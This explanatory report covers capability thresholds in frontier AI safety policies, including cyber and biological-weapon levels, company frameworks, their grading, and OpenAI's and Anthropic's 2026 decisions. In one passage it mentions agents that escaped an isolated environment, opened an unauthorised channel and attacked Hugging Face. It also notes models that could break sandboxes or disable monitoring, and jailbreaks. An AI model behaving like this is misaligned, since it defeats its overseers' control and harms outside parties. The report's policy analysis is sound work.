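# Capability thresholds for limiting what AI models can do in cyberspace and the physical world

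## What a capability threshold is and where a limit can act

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI developer or a government requires further safeguards for a model, restricts access to it or stops its development. In cybersecurity, this is usually the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in other people's computers. For the physical world, it is most often the ability to help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general rule that if a model has capability X, its developer must have risk mitigations Y in place and must, if necessary, delay release or further development until they are.

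Those mitigations are safeguards, which are any measures that lower the chance of harm from a capability the model has. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, run a classifier (a separate program that judges whether a request or an answer falls in a forbidden class), watch for misuse, or restrict who gets access. A threshold lets a company keep building more capable models while it adds protections to each. A ceiling is stricter because it sets a level of capability that developers must not pass, by agreement or by law, until they have met a stated condition.

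### Why a developer cannot leave out the dangerous part

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and one skill serves many uses. This follows from how developers make it. They train a very large program to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code, then use instructions and further training to bring out particular abilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most modern AI this way, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The training text includes working programs, accounts of old security flaws and chemistry textbooks. A model that predicts all of it well has learned something from each, and it has no separate hacking component that an engineer could remove.

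In software, the harmful skill and the useful one are nearly the same. A programmer checking code for mistakes and an intruder looking for a way in search for the same errors. An ability that serves both protective and harmful ends is called dual-use. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, on security tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* attributes the model's skill at them to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Biology presents a similar problem. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gives the example of research skills that speed up drug discovery and could also make a biological weapon easier to develop. Developers can try to make a model incapable of helping with a given subject,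 though the Carnegie Endowment primer notes that this has its own difficulties. With code, the harmful skill is hardly a separate subject that developers could remove.

Developers also often learn what a new model can do only after they have built it, as PYMNTS notes in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand when OpenAI's models would reach their present skill in cybersecurity and mathematics. He expects more surprises, of kinds the company cannot name and may not be testing for. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023. Two years before it tested Mythos Preview, the best available models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when the testers gave it network access and told it to attack. Developers therefore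 have to measure what they have built and then decide what to do about the result, and a threshold settles part of that decision in advance.

### Four things a threshold can measure

The simplest quantity to measure is computing power, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk". A developer can count operations exactly and forecast them before training starts, but the count is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data, better optimisation and new model designs as ways to get more ability out of the same computation, so the small models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable over time. Lowering the threshold would catch them, but it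 would also bring in many models that can do nothing dangerous. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, conclude that computing power should serve only as a first filter to find the models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Evaluators can test for this ability with questions and exercises, which gives a more direct measure of the danger than counting training operations. But these tests show little about who will use the system or how.

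An outcome threshold is defined by the harm a model could enable. Meta's framework names catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that would lead to them, and assessors then judge whether the model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces one scenario, in which small groups of low or moderate skill become able to succeed at complex chemical and biological work. A model with extensive knowledge of biology could still fall below this threshold if such groups would fail for other reasons.

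Risk thresholds directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. For AI, Koessler and colleagues imagine a rule that a system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Risk thresholds are the most principled of the four types because they limit what people care about. They would also let a regulator hold cyber and biological risk to the same standard, measured in deaths or dollars. But AI risk is hard to estimate, because developers have little history to draw on, unlike aviation regulators with their long records of how parts fail, and must account for people who cause harm on purpose.

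Companies often use two of these kinds in sequence. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer does a second assessment to judge whether the risk that remains after safeguards is low enough for release or further training.

### Expected harm, and why capability stands in for it

A number for risk needs at least three ingredients:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

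*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds on this product by splitting the first term into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. In an invented example, 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. Expected harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $500,000, or $10 million a year. If the groups then use a model that lets them make twice as many attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, expected harm rises to 2,000 × 0.03 × $500,000, or $30 million a year.

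The difference comes from uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available to them. A developer who tests the model on hacking exercises gets evidence about the move from 2% to 3%. The exercises provide far less evidence about the doubling of attempts, which depends on how many criminals adopt the tool and what it saves them, and almost none about damage, which depends on the victims and their defences. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) raises this objection to capability testing. It separates a model's technical ability from the outside factors that govern adoption, and reports that adoption by attackers was still low when it was published. By the end of that year, Murray and colleagues could cite cases in which AI had meaningfully helped attackers.

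Murray and colleagues tried to estimate the missing terms, and their results show why developers fall back on capability. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change, for one type of attack, as models scored higher on two standard tests. They gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, and the spread widened as the test tasks got harder. The researchers extended the method to nine scenarios by using language models as simulated experts. In seven of the nine, current AI raised the estimated harm, and no single factor accounted for most of the rise across the set. If that is right, a test that mainly reflects an attack's chance of success misses a good part of the risk. But the researchers advise against using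 their exact figures for decisions.

Developers thus use capability as a proxy for risk, which they cannot measure directly. One drawback is that a company that never estimates the risk cannot show how far its safeguards have reduced it. As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues propose that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which abilities would push the risk above that level, and set those abilities as the capability thresholds for daily decisions. They add that companies tend to consider whether an ability *could* lead to disaster but not how likely that is, which can make a threshold too strict.

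Uplift must also be measured against a baseline, and companies have chosen different ones. In its initial assessments, before accounting for safeguards, Anthropic has compared models with the world of 2023. Meta looks for outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools, including other advanced models. A fixed baseline keeps the standard constant but may penalise a company whose rivals take less care. A moving baseline allows what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", in which small increases in risk accumulate. If each of ten successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% over the previous model, each increase is too small to matter alone, but together they raise it by about 63%.

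### The points at which a limit can act

Suppose someone gives a model the code of a widely used file server and asks it to find the flaw. A developer or a government can intervene at several points between the model's creation and any damage to a real machine.

A limit can first act at training. If nobody trains a model with this skill, the request goes unanswered, but so do many harmless requests for help with code, because the skill comes with general competence. A milder limit is to require a safety argument before training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says that the early company frameworks dealt mainly with the deployment of finished models. According to the Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI now writes such "safety cases" before reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) that it expects to make a model meaningfully more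 capable.

A limit can also act on who holds the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. These are stored in files that can be copied. Anyone who steals the files, or downloads them because the developer has released an open-weight model, can run the model on their own machines and undo its training to refuse. The model will then answer the question about the file server, whatever rules the developer has written for its own customers.

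The next point where a limit can act is release. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives as one of the main reasons that the model could turn flaws into exploits, or working methods of gaining access or control, and combine them into complete attacks. Because of this limit, members of the public could not ask the model about the file server.

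Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Microsoft, Google, the Linux Foundation and others access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws in code they control. This limit, called vetted access, acts on the user, so the people who maintain the file server get an answer that a stranger asking the same question would not. It depends on checks of identity and purpose, which a patient attacker may try to pass by deception.

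A developer can also judge each request individually. The model may refuse it, or a classifier may block the exchange. But a software maintainer and an intruder can send identical requests. The developer can allow the model to search for flaws and block it from writing exploits, though defenders also use exploits, for instance to prove that a flaw is serious. People also find phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get around a model's training. The 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer described getting models to reliably refuse harmful requests, without refusing nearly everything else, as an open problem.

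Finally, a limit can act on the model's connection to outside systems. If the model can only return text, a person still has to act on it. With network access, the model can try to exploit a software flaw on a live server, and with access to laboratory equipment, it could also carry out physical steps. This limit has to hold inside the company too, where vetting customers does not help. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes how, in 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) escaped an isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for several days.

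Limits near the start of this path guard against more harm, but most of them also block more useful work. Secure custody is the exception because it has little effect on legitimate customers. The controls on users and requests also depend on it.

### From the first frameworks to twelve policies

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such company policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. Its safety levels were loosely modelled on the US government's standards for handling dangerous biological materials. OpenAI followed late that year with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

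In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The text allowed them to define the thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or setting of use. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 twelve had published policies, and METR compared the elements each policy contained.

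| Element | Policies that contain it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability, such as internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security of the model's parameters | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing meant to draw out the model's full ability | 7 |

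The policies of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA contain no capability thresholds in METR's sense. Magic and xAI have thresholds but do not commit to drawing out a model's full ability when they test for them, and a weak test can miss that a model has crossed a threshold. Amazon and xAI state conditions for halting deployment but not for halting development. The table records what companies wrote, not whether they complied, and the policies change. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts one of Nathan Calvin's complaints about the company, that version 3 abandons its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk.

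### Where people would put the limit

The company frameworks set the limit at particular dangerous abilities and require matching safeguards for any model that has one. Supporters of vetted access would rather limit who can use the ability, so that defenders have it before attackers do. Pachocki wants all the leading developers to observe a ceiling on overall capability until they can monitor their models better. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the proposal in an essay of 30 November 2026, and would have the laboratories agree on the limits among themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law under which public agencies or licensed outside testers could block the training or deployment of a model, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Others would limit harmful conduct and the number of systems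 left open to attack, rather than the models themselves, because harm depends so much on who attacks and how well the target is defended.

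## Capability levels that trigger safeguards against cyberattack

Most leading developers describe dangerous levels of ability in advance and test each new model for them. OpenAI has two such levels for cybersecurity, High and the more serious Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a High model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm here means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

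The main reason to fix the level early is that a company that has just finished a model is under pressure from customers and rivals to release it, which makes it a bad time to decide how much danger is too much. If the company wrote its rule a year before, staff who want to delay the launch can point to it, and outsiders can see whether the company relaxes it. An early rule also gives engineers time to build the safeguards. OpenAI was already planning in December 2025 as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model breaks into practice systems to find a hidden string, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a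 precaution. Some secondary accounts wrongly name GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model that OpenAI also rated High, as the first.

Developers also argue that capability levels keep the burden of safeguards in proportion to the risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a smaller model derived from one below High ordinarily needs no extra measures, and the company's reviewers should choose safeguards that cause as little disruption as possible. OpenAI holds that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability. If it can stop criminals from using a model to write exploits, it can keep selling that model to people who repair software. This approach requires levels clear enough for a tester to tell whether a model has reached them.

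### The levels, company by company

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes its members' cyber thresholds in January 2026. These often cover models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and models that carry out whole attacks by themselves. Nearly every company also treats zero-days, flaws unknown to those who could fix them, as a sign of danger.

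The table summarizes the levels. The wording for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon dates from January 2026. The account of those three companies' duties draws on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), which graded the policies of twelve companies.

| Company | Level | What puts a model there | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
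| OpenAI | High | It removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, by automating either whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | Secure the parameters during development; add safeguards before outside release and before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI | Critical | It builds zero-day exploits for many hardened systems unaided, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Add safeguards during development; halt development until the company has specified what would suffice |
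| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | It helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Meet a security level from a published scale; consider deployment safeguards from a list of options |
| Microsoft | High | It gives people of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | Apply security measures tied to the level; test the model again with safeguards in place |
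| Microsoft | Critical | It helps low-skilled people exploit major flaws, or enables experts to attack hardened targets in new ways | As for High |
| Amazon | Critical | It gives a moderately skilled person material help in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation | Add safeguards and test again; no particular measure belongs to the level |
| Meta | High | Its release could contribute substantially to a listed scenario of catastrophe | Release only after validated safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |
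| Meta | Critical | Its further development could do so, or its release would uniquely enable a scenario and safeguards cannot prevent this | As for High, and continue development only if the risk is acceptable |

Amazon's threshold is easier to test than most because it describes the person being helped as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber work. Evaluators could recruit such people, give half of them the model and compare the results. Google DeepMind specifies neither a person nor a task, so its evaluators have to decide how much help is "sufficient" and how much harm is "severe". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement to interpret words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material". It also notes that most thresholds concern low-skilled attackers rather than the well-resourced state groups that may be able to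 do the most harm.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a more exact threshold from Magic, a company that builds coding models. One test is whether the model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days, or of breaking critical infrastructure, by at least a factor of ten. Another is whether a talented computer science undergraduate with the model, three months and $1 million of computing would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Nobody can run the second test on a real power grid, and "substantial" is still a matter of opinion. But the threshold names specific quantities, so evaluators who disagreed about it would know which ones they disagreed on.

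According to Jackson and colleagues, Anthropic had described dangerous cyber abilities in two documents but had not set a formal level comparable to OpenAI's High. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, described the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for instance by discovering chains of zero-day exploits. Jackson and colleagues found no risk level attached to that description. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, from December 2025, sorts AI-enabled cyber offences into tiers, but they note that it does not explicitly link them to thresholds.

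xAI's 2025 framework has no cyber threshold at all. The company relied on what it called a "basic refusal policy" for cyber misuse and promised to publish more thresholds later. According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft of the framework did contain specific capability thresholds, and xAI's model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's levels on cyber tests. The final version appeared in August without them. This does not show that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but a company that commits in advance is supposed to avoid exactly this sequence.

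### What High and Critical oblige OpenAI to do

Cybersecurity is the only category in which a High rating requires OpenAI to guard against the model itself as well as its users. The framework's reason is that a model that can break out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) or disable monitoring could prevent OpenAI from tracking any other risk. Before large-scale internal use, the company must therefore show that a misaligned model (one that acts against its developers' intentions) would not cause severe harm.

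Test scores are only part of the evidence OpenAI uses to rate a model. The company decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold, and its staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group considers the scores alongside other evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees leadership's decisions.

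The requirement is much stricter at the Critical level, where OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework specified none, though the company said it expected to update the text before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on GreaterWrong, points out this gap and concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment.

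OpenAI had to act on the rule sixteen months later. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, it added in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. On 1 September, it rated Astra Critical under the 2025 definition in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its new safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later.

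Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what counts as specifying a standard. The company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August and described two dangers that the safeguards had to cover: malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. But it settled on those requirements and judged that it had met them within 25 days of its first warning. The framework contained no standard fixed beforehand, so outsiders could not compare the safeguards with one. OpenAI has since added a general rule, explained in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before outside release.

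### A close reading of "Critical"

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working zero-day exploits for them, at every level of severity, when equipped with tools but "without human intervention". The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a general goal.

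The two conditions describe different skills, and a model that meets either one is Critical. A model would meet only the first if it found a new flaw in each of forty well-protected products overnight and wrote a working exploit for each, but followed textbook methods on a company's network and got stuck after the first machine. A model would meet only the second if, asked only to obtain a bank's customer records, it got in through an unfamiliar combination of stolen passwords and the bank's own administrative tools, without using a zero-day.

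The first condition is the hardest to apply because "many" could mean five systems or five hundred, and OpenAI does not explain how to count them. If forty products share one faulty component, an evaluator could count one success or forty. In its account of its expert tests on Astra, OpenAI mentions one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. That is enough only if "many" is a judgement about how far the skill would extend to other systems.

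"Hardened" normally describes a system whose owners have added protections beyond the default. A browser that confines each web page and a factory controller cut off from the internet are both hardened, but attacking them takes different skills. The word also separates the two levels, since High refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and Critical to "hardened" ones, but neither term is defined. The forum found little agreement among companies even on the meaning of security "best practice". "Critical systems" is also open to argument. OpenAI's description of the risk mentions military and industrial systems and its own infrastructure, so a strict reader might not count a web browser, however many people use it.

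A model could meet OpenAI's plain-language summary of the threshold without meeting the definition, even though both appear in the same announcement, *Path to Astra*. Suppose an engineer restarts a model twice when it stalls and tells it which of three leads to follow, and the model then produces an exploit. Strictly, a person intervened, but the model still worked "without a person guiding each step", which fits the summary's wording. The summary also mentions "well-protected systems" without requiring them to be critical, and leaves out the severity levels.

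The choice of reading matters because a model that stays at High can remain in development under the ordinary rules. A defender of OpenAI could argue that exact numbers would soon become obsolete and that vague wording lets a cautious company act early, as OpenAI did on 7 August. But the same wording would also let a company in a hurry wait. The definition does little to constrain either choice, so much depends on the Safety Advisory Group and on who can overrule it.

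### Meta's thresholds start from the damage

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its policy, begins with three cyber outcomes that the company wants to prevent. The first is a cheaper or easier cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The second is damage on that scale from the automated discovery and exploitation of zero-days in popular software. The scenario for this outcome involves flaws that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find. The third is damage from fraud, extortion and scams.

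This approach can catch dangers that a test of hacking skill would miss. A model could hold thousands of conversations with fraud victims and move their money between accounts without ever writing an exploit. OpenAI's cyber thresholds would not clearly cover that model, but Meta's third outcome would. Conversely, a model might show great skill by writing an exploit for a well-protected program that controls nothing important, which would not make any of Meta's outcomes more likely.

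Meta argues that thresholds based on outcomes last longer because the disasters worth preventing change less than models' abilities. But its own scenarios have changed. The first version described the compromise of a fully patched corporate network with the best available protection. The second requires only security typical of that kind of organisation, so it covers attacks on less protected victims, but it also requires large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, without giving a figure for either. Meta used to compare the cost of an attack with the black-market price of similar services. It now uses what would be feasible without frontier AI as the baseline, so a rival's equally dangerous model no longer makes Meta's look harmless.

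In practice Meta still has to test abilities, and for hacking it gives unusually specific rules. Testers first set the model simple capture-the-flag challenges and allow ten attempts at each. If its success rate stays below 75% in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and stops there. This is a sensitive trigger. If a model has the same chance *p* of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is

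1 − (1 − *p*)^10

and this reaches 75% when *p* is only about 13%. A model that fails six times out of seven can therefore trigger the next stage. Meta then provisionally rates it High and does not release it until it has finished harder tests. One example of a result that would confirm the rating is a complete break-in to a realistic corporate network that sets off no alarms. Another is working code that exploits a critical flaw in a popular program.

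Meta promises stronger protection for a model's parameters at the High level without qualification, but at the Critical level it promises protection only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", even though theft would be worse at that level.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, all at the research organisation SaferAI, compared the frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They wrote 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it treats them, and who makes and checks the decisions. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on every criterion and gave less credit for the wording "may consider" than for "will". The table shows the companies discussed above except Magic, which scored 11% overall.

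| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
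| Best score on each criterion, combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The scores are low partly because they measure companies against aviation, which has had decades to develop its rules. The bottom row is a fairer target because at least one company had already done each thing it includes. A company that matched the best practice of its peers in every area would have scored three times the median.

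The most damaging finding for cyber thresholds is that no company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, although companies described, at least loosely, the ability that should trigger them. No company stated what probability of severe harm it would accept, or showed that its safeguards would keep the risk below such a limit. The newer version of Meta's framework sets minimum refusal rates for biological weapons but none for cyberattack. Oversight was also weak, with seven of the twelve frameworks giving no role to internal auditors.

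The study graded documents, so a careful company that publishes little could score below a careless one that promises a lot. It also gave credit for having a threshold without checking whether the level was sensible. SaferAI based the criteria on its own earlier work and had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. Other graders have ranked the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5%, for example, because it also counts what companies do outside their frameworks.

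### Anthropic's rewrite and the pledge to pause

Stelling and colleagues also looked for binding promises to stop when safeguards fall short. The highest score was 50%, which four companies reached. Anthropic was one of them because version 2.2 of its policy committed it to pause training more capable models.

Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, after the grading had closed. The new policy dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company rebuilt the policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Nathan Calvin complained about this change.

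Anthropic had already given the reasoning for such an exception in version 2.2. It argued that if another developer had built an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", so it might lower its own requirements. OpenAI has a similar clause with more conditions. To relax its safeguards, it must rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a system, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

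The argument has some force, because a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one and leave the world no safer. But the main reason to set a threshold early was to make the company stop even when competition made it want to continue, and the new exception lets it continue when competition is close. Every developer in a tight race could invoke the same exception at once, and none would stop. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their risk against each other's could weaken their standards together.

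## Thresholds for weapons, laboratories, industrial equipment and robots

A model can affect the physical world by advising a person who then does the work, or by operating equipment itself. Developers have written capability thresholds mainly for advice about biological and chemical weapons. Most limits for industrial equipment, robots and military weapons come from product safety law and military policy, which restrict the machine or its use.

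### The threshold that six companies share

Companies agree more closely about biological weapons than about cyberattack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) compared the thresholds of six members and found that, with slight variations, they depend on whether the model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. Few people have the training to make such a weapon, and hardly any of them want to. The usual worry is that a model that supplied the expertise to anyone who asked would greatly enlarge this group, making it more likely to include someone malicious.

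The table gives the wording of May 2025, some of which companies have since changed. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Company | Who receives the help | What the help must achieve | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A person who is not an expert in the subject | Let them reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Other publicly available research and tools |
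| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | Significantly assist them in obtaining, producing or deploying a CBRN weapon | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | A person or group with few resources | Substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties | None in the wording |
| Meta | Small cells of low or moderate skill | Let them succeed at complex chemical and biological work | Existing tools |
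| Microsoft (Critical) | A person of low skill | Significantly lower the barriers to a known CBRN threat | None in the wording |
| OpenAI (High) | A novice with a basic relevant background | Give meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools of 2021 |

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the baseline. Suppose a new model is no more useful to a novice than the chatbots already on sale, but far more useful than a search engine was in 2021. Under OpenAI's wording, the whole gain since 2021 would count, so the model could be rated High. Amazon's wording covers only the gain over what the public already has, and this model offers no such gain. The forum regards the right baseline as an open question.

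The forum also warns that information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, because a person still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. It therefore recommends using the shared threshold mainly to decide when a model needs closer assessment or more safeguards. It advises developers to combine several kinds of test, since no single result is likely to show whether a model has crossed the threshold.

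### OpenAI's and Anthropic's levels

OpenAI's High level is its version of the shared threshold. A model reaches the Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also reaches Critical if it can use connected tools and equipment to complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. This second condition is unusual because it covers a model that does the physical work, and it applies even if the threat is already known.

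Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also defines two thresholds, which the company's system cards (its published reports on each model's tests and safeguards) shorten to CB-1 and CB-2. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them, with a serious potential for catastrophic damage.

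CB-2 concerns novel weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Anthropic assumes that the main barrier to making them is a shortage of people with enough expertise, perhaps a few hundred worldwide. A model crosses CB-2 if it can substitute for one of these specialists. The test is whether a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one.

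Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026, saying that it would better match the danger the company had in mind (Anthropic, 2026). ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' terms, notes that Anthropic called the revision a clarification. The previous version described help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The equivalent threshold in 2025 included "substantially accelerating existing processes" as one example. The new test looks harder to meet. A model that halved the time an expert team needed would arguably have crossed the 2025 threshold, but it would not cross the present one if the team still had to hire the specialist.

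The two thresholds also leave out skilled groups that use a model to make a known and highly dangerous agent, because CB-1 covers only people with a basic background and CB-2 covers only novel weapons. Meta treats this case as a separate catastrophic outcome. Its other two biological and chemical outcomes roughly correspond to Anthropic's thresholds.

For models past CB-1, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it calls ASL-3, which include classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks, and security for the model's parameters. Past CB-2, it would extend protections of that strength to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on how to detect the most worrying threats early. It recommends a stricter standard for all developers, but says it cannot commit to that standard alone. Developers would have to show that even well-resourced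 attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards or misuse stolen parameters. This would probably require "SL4" security, a level that the research organisation RAND defined with state hackers in mind.

### Where developers have placed their models

The earliest ratings were precautions. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping novices. That July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and use software for its user, as High, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

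| Date | Model | Placement for biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 protections, as a precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, as a precaution |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | CB-1 likely crossed |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High |
| October 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-6 | High |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | CB-2 not crossed |
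| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | High |

By 2026 the developers had more evidence. According to *CB Threat Models*, unofficial notes on the system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 because it gave specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time. High also no longer applies only to the most advanced models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies it to all three models in that family, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

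GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, shows how a developer reaches such a rating and how refusals can hide what a model is able to answer. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model at the time. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and answered 63.3% correctly, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and answered 78.3% correctly. Astra's score alone would therefore have led people to underestimate what the shared parameters can do.

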